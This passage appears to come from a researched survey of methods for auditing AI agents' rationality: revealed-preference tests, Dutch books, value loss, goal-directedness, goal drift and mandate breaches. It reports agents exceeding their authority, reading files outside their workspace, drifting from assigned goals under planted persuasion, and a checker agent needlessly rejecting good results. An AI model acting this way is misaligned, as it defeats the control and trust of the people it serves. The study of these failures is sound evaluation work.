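In week 1 the agent chose the first bundle although the second was 2 dollars cheaper. In week 2 it chose the second although the first was 2 dollars cheaper. Each bundle is therefore revealed to be better than the other, which violates GARP. The agent buys more of whichever product has become more expensive. If it had swapped the two orders, the hospital would have got the same six boxes of each product for 16 dollars instead of 20.

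Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains why economists rely on this condition. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that an agent's purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that increases with the amount of goods fits all of them. This is compatible with Shah's proof that every policy maximises some utility function, because Shah's function can reward anything, including ordering gloves in week 1. Afriat's function depends only on the amounts bought, and since it must increase with them, it rules out an agent that is indifferent between everything.

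Passing GARP doesn't show that an agent is thrifty. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that an agent can pass even when it would clearly have saved money by buying its larger bundle when prices were lower. Suppose it buys one box of each of two products in a week when both cost 1 dollar, and two boxes of each the next week, when both cost 2. It could not have afforded the larger bundle with what it spent the first week, so its choices satisfy GARP. It still spends 10 dollars on goods it could have had for 8 by buying the larger bundle in the first week and storing the extra boxes.

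### Three measures of a violation

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so economists have devised several ways to measure how badly a set of choices fails. Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, shrinks the agent's budgets until the conflict disappears. At level $e$, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than $e$ times what the agent spent. In the example, each order reveals a strict preference as long as

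$$8 < 10e, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad e > 0.8.$$

At exactly 0.8, the other bundle would cost the whole reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and the conflict disappears, which makes the index 0.8. Roughly, the orders are consistent with an agent that wastes up to a fifth of its money.

The money pump index measures how much somebody could extract from the agent. A trader could buy the bundle with more masks for 8 dollars in week 1 and sell it to the agent for 10 in week 2. The trader could also buy the bundle with more gloves for 8 dollars in week 2 and sell it for 10 when the first prices return. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) gives the formula for the sum extracted, which here comes to 4 dollars. Dividing by what the agent spent gives the index:

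$$\frac{(10-8)+(10-8)}{10+10} = 0.2.$$

The Houtman-Maks index counts choices instead of money. It is the size of the largest set of choices that are consistent with one another. Either order is consistent alone, but the two together are not, so the index is one out of two.

These measures can give very different results. If each alternative bundle had cost 9.90 instead of 8, Afriat's index would rise to 0.99 and the money pump index would fall to 0.01, but the Houtman-Maks index would still be one out of two. Suppose instead that the agent places 98 more orders of 10 dollars each, none of which adds a conflict. The Houtman-Maks index rises to 99 out of 100, but Afriat's index stays at 0.8 because it depends on the worst conflict, and the average loss per money pump stays at 0.2. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes a fourth measure, the minimum cost index, which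 depends on both the number of violations and their size. It is the lowest total cost of removing enough comparisons to break every cycle, as a share of all spending. Removing one 2-dollar comparison is enough here, so the extra orders would lower the index from 0.1 to 0.002.

Afriat's index can also miss a violation. Suppose the alternative cost exactly 10 dollars in week 1 and 8 in week 2. The agent still violates GARP, but the slightest cut in its budget removes the week 1 comparison, so Afriat's index is 1, while the money pump index is 0.1. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random almost surely avoids such ties.

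An auditor should therefore report a money measure to show what inconsistency could cost the hospital, and count choices to show how widespread it is.

### Probabilities that add up

An agent's probabilities can also conflict with one another. The axioms of probability require that no probability is negative, that an event that is certain has probability 1, and that the probability of either of two mutually exclusive events happening is the sum of their probabilities. So the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1.

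To test this, an auditor could ask the purchasing agent how likely Alder is to deliver by Friday and, in a separate conversation, how likely it is not to. Suppose the answers are 0.7 and 0.5. An agent that bets on these numbers would pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if Alder is on time, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $1.20 and gets back $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent's probabilities are open to a Dutch book if and only if they cannot all belong to one coherent set.

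Andrews proposes measuring incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stake. In the example, the bettor puts half a dollar on each ticket and makes

$$0.5 \times (0.7 + 0.5 - 1) = 0.10.$$

Checking only negations would miss other errors. An agent might assign probabilities of 0.4 to Alder being on time, 0.6 to Alder being late, and 0.5 to both Alder and Birch being on time. The first two probabilities correctly sum to 1, but both suppliers being on time cannot be more likely than Alder being on time. A bettor could buy a ticket on Alder from the agent for 40 cents, sell the agent a ticket on both for 50 cents, and keep at least 10 cents whatever happened. Andrews's measure covers all such relations because it searches over every combination of bets and every possible outcome.

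Language models often fail these tests. Andrews reports that Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found systematic incoherence in several families of models. Paleka and colleagues (2025) found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

An agent could also pass both the probability test and GARP but combine its beliefs and preferences incorrectly. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a test for this. The agent divides a budget among contracts that each pay out in a different state of the world, and the test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function (which values each extra dollar no more than the last) could explain every allocation. Andrews found no study that had applied the test to a language model. However, Yamin and colleagues found mismatches between models' stated probabilities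 and their medical decisions, which suggests that some models would fail.

### Budget experiments with language models

The earliest results date from 2023, when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews reports that the model's average score on Afriat's index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which limited the model's opportunities to make inconsistent choices.

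People's results can look quite different on a harder test. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people each chose among three goods under 50 budgets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average Afriat index was 0.870. This average should not be compared directly with GPT-3.5's 0.997 because the tasks differed, and Aguiar and Kashaev cite evidence that the index is highly sensitive to the design of the experiment.

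*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated this kind of test on four models, with 100 simulations in each domain. The GPT and DeepSeek models were more consistent than the Llama and Qwen models. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which a professional persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced a model's compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise describes such results as sensitive to the prompt, model, version and domain. An old score may therefore no longer apply after a hospital changes its agent's system prompt.

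*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four axioms of preference more directly. For completeness, the researchers asked each question twice with the options swapped, and recorded a violation if the model called the options incomparable or changed its answer. For transitivity, they asked about every pair among three options. For continuity, they offered a choice between 20 dollars and a gamble that paid either 30 or 10, raised the chance of 30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. For independence, they added the same third outcome to both options and checked whether the preference reversed.

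Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more consistently than those that didn't, across different model families and sizes. But the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so a failure on those tests could be an arithmetic mistake rather than an unstable preference. The completeness test also doesn't distinguish incomplete preferences from a habit of picking by position. A model that always picks the first option fails the test, although it may never have compared the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered, so the same model would get a perfect score on that measure.

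These hypothetical choices can be odd for a language model. In one example from Tak and colleagues, a model was asked to choose between receiving 20 dollars and 30 dollars. It wrote at length that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered that it preferred the 30 dollars. A choice like this may reflect how the model interpreted the question more than any preference.

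### Moral choices and value ladders

There is no obvious calculation for choosing between moral values, so a model's consistency has to come from something else. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and told them to choose the worse one. Each description showed a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They directly read the probability that the model gave to each answer, so they did not have to ask each question repeatedly.

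A model that divides its probability between two answers has not necessarily contradicted itself, so the researchers used three standards:

- A single ranking of the seven principles agrees with the model's choices with at least 50% probability in every pair. The models met this standard in 36 of the 60 sets, whereas a chooser that settled each pair by a coin flip would do so about 0.24% of the time.
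- The same holds with at least 90% probability. The models managed this in only 8 sets, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of them.
- The model's probabilities could come from drawing one of several transitive rankings at random each time. This was true of 13 sets.

The last standard has a simple consequence. Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that the model judges $x$ worse than $y$. Then for any three violations,

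$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1.$$

If a model is certain that $x$ is worse than $y$ and that $y$ is worse than $z$, every ranking it draws from puts $x$ above $z$. The model therefore cannot be evenly split between $x$ and $z$, since that would make the sum 1.5.

A model could reasonably rank the principles differently depending on how severe the violations are, but the order of the two descriptions should not affect its ranking. Yet swapping the order alone changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second-least serious in the other.

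When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all severities and orders, four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets. Averaging can hide contradictions. Suppose the purchasing agent always picks Birch over Cedar, Cedar over Dogwood and Dogwood over Birch when its order form lists the suppliers one way, and makes the opposite choices when the form lists them the other way. Its choices are circular both times, but the average probability for every pair is 0.5, which satisfies both the 50% standard and the inequality above. An auditor should therefore test each set of choices before pooling them.

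Wasson and colleagues had to turn reasoning off because their method relies on the first word of the answer. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models with and without reasoning. They were responding to Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who claimed that language models have coherent values and that larger models have more coherent ones.

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether improving one option made the model choose it more often. Suppose the purchasing agent is offered the same masks with delivery on Friday, then Thursday, then Wednesday, each time against the same rival offer. If it prefers earlier delivery, it should never become less likely to choose the masks as the delivery date gets earlier. The researchers built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which one valued feature grew stronger at each step. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20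 times each, and counted how often the model's rate of choosing the ladder statement rose or stayed the same at every step.

Across 16 model configurations, this held for 59.5% of the sequences on average, and the results ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the researchers compared two steps of the same ladder directly, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. So the models mostly recognised the improvements but didn't reliably apply them when choosing against something else. Six models appear both with and without reasoning:

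| Model | Share of sequences with no fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, and it helped the smallest GPT model most. Larger models did not reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both times.

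The measure is much stricter than transitivity. A sequence fails if the model chooses one step 19 times out of 20 and the next step 18 times, even though it clearly prefers both to the rival statement. The models' rates still mostly rose, and a curve that never falls fitted them closely on average. The measure is also too lenient in one respect, since a model that ignored the improvements would never show a fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, but its average curve was notably flat, and it had the fewest sequences with a statistically clear rise. It also wrote the ladders, which may have helped it, although people revised some of them and another model checked them all. The study gives good reason to doubt that these models have fully coherent values, but its percentages do not measure how often the models chose irrationally.

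Context can also change choices about practical tasks. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a software project's own demonstration, describes GPT-4o-mini screening a job applicant. The model chose to arrange a phone interview rather than put the application on hold. When the project added rejection as a third option, the model chose to put the application on hold. No single ranking of the three actions fits both choices.

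### Money pumps

The most common argument that such violations are irrational, and not just untidy, goes as follows:

1. An agent that violates one of the axioms would accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off by its own preferences.
2. A rational agent would not accept such a series.
3. So an agent that violates one of the axioms is irrational.

The argument is strongest for transitivity. If the purchasing agent with circular preferences would pay a dollar for each move to a supplier it prefers, it can go from Birch to Dogwood to Cedar and back to Birch. Like the candy-bar shopper, it ends up where it started, but with less money (three dollars less), and its preferences give it no reason to stop.

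*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a related argument about future AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans. This argument replaces the second premise with a prediction that such systems will not be exploitable, because developers will put a lot of work into making them competent and being exploitable interferes with competence. On this argument, the systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

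Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest argument involves an agent that prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but would always take $B$ over any gamble between $A$ and $C$. Let $A$ be a normal delivery, $B$ a late delivery and $C$ a contaminated one. Let $A^-$ be a normal delivery that costs a cent more, which the agent still prefers to a late one. Then for every probability $p$ below 1,

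$$A^- \succ B \succ pA + (1-p)C.$$

The agent would pay a cent to remove a 10% risk of contamination, and the same cent to remove a risk of one in a billion. Although this may seem excessive, the agent is not certain to lose, because it gets a real reduction in risk for its money. Bales doubts that advanced systems would necessarily avoid such "quasi-exploitation". A hospital might want such an agent, since a rule never to risk contaminated masks violates continuity if taken literally.

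Completeness is more contested. Suppose the agent cannot rank Birch's masks against Cedar's better-fitting ones, with or without a one-dollar discount on Birch's. It might exchange the discounted Birch masks for Cedar's, then exchange Cedar's for Birch's at full price. Neither exchange goes against its preferences, but it ends up with the same masks it started with at a price one dollar higher.

The agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. It may still move to Cedar, but it will then refuse Birch's masks at full price. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore need not be exploitable. Bales reports that Elliott Thornley has argued that no exploitability argument succeeds in showing that advanced AI will have complete preferences.

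Bales suspects that such an argument does succeed for his purpose, which is to predict what an AI system will do rather than explain how it makes decisions. The purpose might matter because an agent that moves to Cedar and then refuses Birch at full price behaves, over that series of offers, just like an agent that ranks Cedar's masks above Birch's. An observer could predict its refusal without knowing that its preferences were incomplete. The rule also depends on the agent remembering what it has given up. If a separate instance of the model handles each exchange and has no record of the others, the agent could still lose the dollar.

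Andrews cites 2025 experiments in which Chadwick and colleagues constructed Dutch books and money pumps that could exploit language models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Even an ordinary supplier could do something similar to the hospital's mask-buying agent if it learned how the agent chose and changed its offers accordingly. The practical case for fixing an inconsistency therefore depends partly on who can make offers to the agent and how often.

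### Harmless violations and consistent bad goals

Some apparent violations have rational explanations. The hospital's needs may have changed between week 1 and week 2, so an auditor should apply GARP only to weeks when its needs were similar. A new option can also give the agent information. If a form that usually offers "accept" and "inspect" also includes "return as contaminated", the agent has a good reason to inspect a delivery that it would otherwise accept.

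PrefGraph also reports that the model refused to choose any mild response to severe violations of content rules. The consistency test counted this as a contradiction, but PrefGraph suggests treating it instead as a hard limit on what the model will do.

People also disagree about which axioms an agent should satisfy. Suppose an agent would rather bet on a fair coin than on an unknown supplier being on time, and would also rather bet on the coin than on the supplier being late. No probability explains both preferences, because the chances of being on time and being late would both have to be below one half. These preferences violate expected utility theory, but Andrews notes that some people might want a system facing real uncertainty to be wary of unknown odds. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3, the small reasoning model they studied most closely, substantially preferred known odds to unknown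 ones. Whether that is a fault depends on how cautious the hospital wants its agent to be about new suppliers.

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible goal, like the machine that only makes paperclips. Andrews points out that its probabilities can be perfectly coherent and still absurd. He also reports that Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals.

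Suppose the manager gives the purchasing agent a weekly budget for masks and gloves, and it spends everything on gloves whatever the prices, leaving the hospital with no masks. Its purchases still satisfy GARP, its Afriat index is 1, and nobody can run a money pump against it. A utility function equal to the number of gloves explains every order it has placed.

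## Failing the assigned goal or mandate

An agent that buys supplies for a hospital and spends its whole budget on gloves is consistent, but it leaves the hospital without masks. To measure that failure, an auditor needs a goal from outside the agent and a way to score each action against it.

### Value loss

Value loss is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action the agent took. In a task with several steps, the value of an action depends partly on what the agent does next. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Qian, Storkey and He, therefore uses the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. The perfectly rational action $a^\circ$ is the one with the highest action value. Any other action $a_h$ at step $h$ has a loss of

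$$L(s_h,a_h) = Q^*(s_h,a_h^\circ) - Q^*(s_h,a_h).$$

In the original choice between Alder and Birch, if their true chances of delivering on time are 0.6 and 0.95, the best order is worth 430 dollars to the hospital. The agent orders from Alder, which is worth 200, and pays a fee of 15 to use a credit card when a bank transfer is free. It loses 230 dollars at the first step and 15 at the second. The total of 245 is the difference between 430 and the 185 the hospital ends up with. No loss is counted twice, because the loss at each step is calculated as if the agent acts perfectly afterwards.

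To assess a whole policy, Qian, Storkey and He add up its expected losses over the $H$ steps of a task, in the states that the agent would reach in deployment:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h}\big[Q^*(s_h,a_h^\circ) - Q^*(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

They call this the expected rational value risk. It usually can't be calculated before deployment, so they also define an empirical rational value risk, $\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)$, which averages the total loss over training episodes. The difference between the two shows how well losses in training predict losses in use.

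This difference has two sources. Suppose the hospital trains its agent in a simulator built from last year's deliveries. If Alder has changed its courier since then, the environment has shifted. If the simulator included only a few shortages, the agent may misjudge a shortage even though nothing has changed, which is a failure to generalise. Qian, Storkey and He prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

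$$|\mathcal{R}-\hat{\mathcal{R}}| \le \underbrace{2HL_sW_1(p_0^\dagger,p_0) + 2H^2L_s(L_p+1)W_1(p^\dagger,p)}_{\text{environment shift}} + \underbrace{2HL_\Pi\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|} + 4\sum_{h}\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h + 6H^2\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4H/\delta)}{2T}}}_{\text{imperfect generalisation}}.$$

Here $W_1$ is a distance between probability distributions. It compares the distributions of starting states ($p_0$) and of the world's responses to actions ($p$) in training with those in deployment (marked $\dagger$). The constants $L_s$, $L_p$ and $L_\Pi$ limit how sharply values and states can change, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $T$ is the number of training episodes. The term $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h$ measures the flexibility of the agent's possible value functions by how well they could fit random noise.

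The bound on the effect of a change in the environment grows with the square of the number of steps, so the same change could have about four times the effect on a task twice as long. The term containing $|\mathcal{A}|$ doesn't shrink with more training, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the gap will disappear, even if the environment never changes.

Qian, Storkey and He tested these ideas in two small simulations. In Taxi-v3, a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right place, and in Cliff Walking, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping off a cliff. Both are simple enough that the researchers could calculate the true action values. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, in versions of the simulations that sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, then deployed it in versions that never did.

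When 10% of actions in training were random, the gap averaged 35.3 in Taxi-v3 and 206.7 in Cliff Walking over five runs. Penalizing large network weights reduced these averages to 15.1 and 150.1 at the strongest setting tested. The evidence for the penalty is mixed, because the 35.3 average had a standard deviation of 22.9 and two of the five penalty settings left the Cliff Walking gap almost unchanged, at 204.5 and 206.7. Varying the training environment also reduced the gap, and a larger difference between training and deployment increased it.

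An agent can also have a small gap and a large loss. One that loses 100 points per episode in both training and deployment has a gap of zero. In these experiments, smaller gaps tended to go with higher rewards, but the correlations were moderate, between −0.32 and −0.56. An auditor who wants to know how badly an agent fails its goal should look at its loss in deployment.

### The true value as the standard

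An agent that acts sensibly on a false belief counts as irrational by this measure, because the measure uses the true value function, which the agent may not know. In Cliff Walking, an agent trained where its moves sometimes take it in the wrong direction would be wise to stay well away from the edge. In deployment its moves always go as intended, so every extra step of the detour is a loss, even though the agent's experience supported its caution.

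Qian, Storkey and He give two reasons for this choice. Modern training is so large and opaque that working out what an agent is capable of could be intractable. They also consider behaviour a more direct guide to how agents interact with people and affect society. The second reason seems stronger. Late masks cause the same trouble in the ward whether the agent misread the delivery date or never had access to it, so true value loss is a good measure of the harm an agent does to the hospital. To choose a remedy, the auditor would also need something like the belief-action gap.

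The true values are usually unknown outside small simulations, so Qian, Storkey and He substitute the agent's learned estimate $\hat{Q}$ and calculate $\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,a_h)$ at each step. This measures loss against the agent's own estimates, so an agent that always takes the action it rates highest has no loss, however wrong its ratings are. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the substitution adds at most $2H\varepsilon$ to the bound over $H$ steps. For a ten-step purchase with errors of up to 5 dollars, that is 100 dollars.

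### How well a goal predicts behaviour

A large value loss could come from an agent that pursues the assigned goal badly or from one that pursues a different goal. Measures of goal-directedness are meant to distinguish these cases. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that the agent pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

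Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The predictor assumes that the mouse picks each direction $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}},$$

where $\beta$ stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At $\beta = 0$ it moves at random. The best fit is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives the right direction a probability of 0.8. The score is the average log probability of the mouse's actual moves under this prediction, minus the same figure for a random guess:

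$$(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets a high score, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its moves perfectly. This is the same problem with minus signs as before. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance could fix it.

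The measure also has to rule out utility functions like Shah's, which reward an agent for doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues do this by defining utility over variables other than the agent's own actions, such as where the cheese ends up. The result then depends on which variables the auditor chooses. An agent that favours whoever answers its emails fastest may look aimless if the auditor records only prices and delivery dates.

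Scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. In a grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to as many as four. An optimal agent's score for reaching the target fell because more policies would reach it by luck. When they instead looked for the goal that best fit the agent's behavior, the score stayed high, since the agent always headed for the nearest target squares. A low score on an easy purchasing task might likewise mean only that almost any order would have been good enough.

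### Using the abilities an agent has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take a different approach and ask whether a model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is what the agent achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random choices achieve, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the agent would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose random choices build a tower of 15 cm, the agent could build one of 17 cm, and it builds one of 16 cm. Its score is 0.5. An agent of limited ability can still score 1 if it does its best.

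The difficult part is estimating $R_{\text{able}}$. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements that were off by about 10%. They could measure each block as often as they liked. Everitt and colleagues also gave each model a separate task of only estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall the towers would have been if the model had measured as carefully in the full task as it did in the separate one.

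Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. This looks a lot like akrasia. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. Encouragement in the system prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash a little, but it still performed below its abilities.

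These results are from models available in early 2025. The researchers left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies, so today's agents may behave quite differently. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. And a model may have learned in training to keep its answers short, in which case taking one measurement could serve a goal the prompt doesn't mention.

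The method quantifies the earlier test for incompetence, which repeats a failed price comparison without the rest of the task. However, neither this measure nor the one by MacDermott and colleagues determines the agent's actual goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when doing so serves that goal, and proposes studying the system's internals as well as its behaviour.

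### Goal drift

An agent may begin with the right goal and gradually abandon it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The agent then received news articles and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no instructions to adopt it.

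Let $\phi$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal. The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without it:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{no pressure}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}}).$$

An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. The subtraction helps keep ordinary incompetence out of the score, since an agent equally bad in both runs scores zero.

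When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was low emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the prompt told the agent that the assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other.

Arike and colleagues also told agents to pursue profit first as a means to lower emissions, then to switch to lowering emissions directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Agents tended to fail more by keeping the old stocks than by buying more of them. A purchasing agent might similarly stop placing new orders with a supplier that has lost its approval but never cancel the standing order, which an auditor who looked only at new orders would miss.

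At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. The models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the competing goal or a mixture of that goal and the assigned one. Such an agent has replaced its assigned goal, so it fails its mandate but is no longer obviously acting against its own goal.

Agents may drift partly because they copy their own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they kept the other messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, agents followed the nonsense more as it accumulated. However, most of the correlations that would support this explanation were not statistically significant.

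Newer models resist drift better, but some still inherit it from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with a stronger prompt and found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Inherited drift is a risk for a hospital that upgrades its agent halfway through a task, or has a cheap model start jobs that a better one finishes.

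In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule in the system prompt. In one experiment, the rule put speed ahead of security, while comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of its ten runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth task. It hardly ever broke the rule when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The agents seem to have drifted mostly towards values they already held, though Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, drifting away from protecting users' privacy.

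Some of this may not count as failure. Some comments in the code looked like official notices, including one that announced a mandatory privacy rule with immediate effect. An employee who read one might reasonably conclude that the company had changed its policy. Menon and colleagues ran another test in which the agent had to put insured emergency patients ahead of uninsured ones, while under pressure to treat the sickest first. An agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front of the queue gets a worse drift score, but many people would approve of its decision.

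*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that evaluators still have no general criterion for distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation. For the purchasing agent, the auditor could settle many cases by checking the list of who may change the agent's goal. The list would permit a change prompted by an email from the manager but not one prompted by an article about rising mask prices.

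Drift can happen without outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, and gives the example of a checking agent that rejects results which already meet the goal. A second agent that checked the hospital's orders might hold up a good one until after Friday.

### The mandate as a set of permitted actions

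"Lowest cost" ranks the purchasing agent's options, but "approved suppliers only" removes some of them. One can therefore treat the mandate's limits as a set $M$ of permitted actions, which may change as the task goes on. The agent breaches the mandate if it takes an action outside $M$. If it stays inside, the fair comparison is with the best permitted action:

$$L_M(a) = \max_{a' \in M} Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a).$$

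The set $M$ is usually smaller than what the agent can technically do. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes technical permission, meaning that the platform won't stop an action, from the authority that somebody has delegated to the agent. The hospital's payment system may accept any supplier in the country, including those that aren't on the approved list.

Breaches need a separate count because a breach can score better on value loss than any permitted order. Suppose the unapproved supplier that charges 300 dollars has a 0.95 chance of delivering on time. An order from it is worth 650 dollars by the goal alone, compared with 430 dollars for the best permitted order, so $L_M = -220$. Subtracting a penalty for each breach wouldn't solve the problem, because the hospital would in effect be setting a price for breaking its rule. With a penalty of 200 dollars, the unapproved order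 would still come out 20 dollars ahead.

An auditor can combine the mandate with the operative goal. In this table, the agent's operative goal is to pay as little as possible for masks that arrive by Friday.

| | Serves the operative goal | Does not serve the operative goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the mandate** | Buys from Birch for 520 dollars, the lowest price from an approved supplier that can deliver by Friday | Buys from Birch for 520 dollars although Cedar, also approved, offers the same masks and delivery date for 480 |
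| **Outside the mandate** | Buys from an unapproved supplier for 300 dollars | Buys from an unapproved supplier for 600 dollars without checking the list or comparing prices |

If the agent's operative goal were to deal with whoever replies fastest, some of these orders would move to a different column, but all would stay in the same row because the rows depend on the hospital's rules. Only the $300 order breaks those rules.

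*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. Across 24 combinations of model settings and the software that runs the agent, this rate did not correlate with how often agents completed the task. GLM 5.3 finished almost every task, but in up to 24.8% of runs it exceeded its authority while finishing. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash read a private finance file outside its workspace and then ran out of steps before finishing, which is closer to the bottom right of the table. A hospital that tracked only completed orders would not detect either kind of breach.

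How often agents cross a boundary depends heavily on whether they have a permitted way to reach the goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents security-testing tasks in which they could reach the goal only by leaving the authorised area. Depending on the model, they did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound for tasks that also have a permitted route. It is still important to test whether agents stop when no permitted route exists, because a hospital needs an agent that reports failure when no approved supplier has masks.

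### Vague and contradictory mandates

A permitted set is easy to write down for a list of suppliers, but most mandates leave a lot unsaid. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts violations into four kinds, which for the purchasing agent might look like this:

- **Explicit prohibition:** the agent buys from a supplier that the manager has ruled out by name.
- **Purpose limitation:** it uses nurses' phone numbers, which the hospital collected for emergencies, to ask them which masks they like.
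- **Data minimisation:** it opens patient records to estimate demand when a stock count would do.
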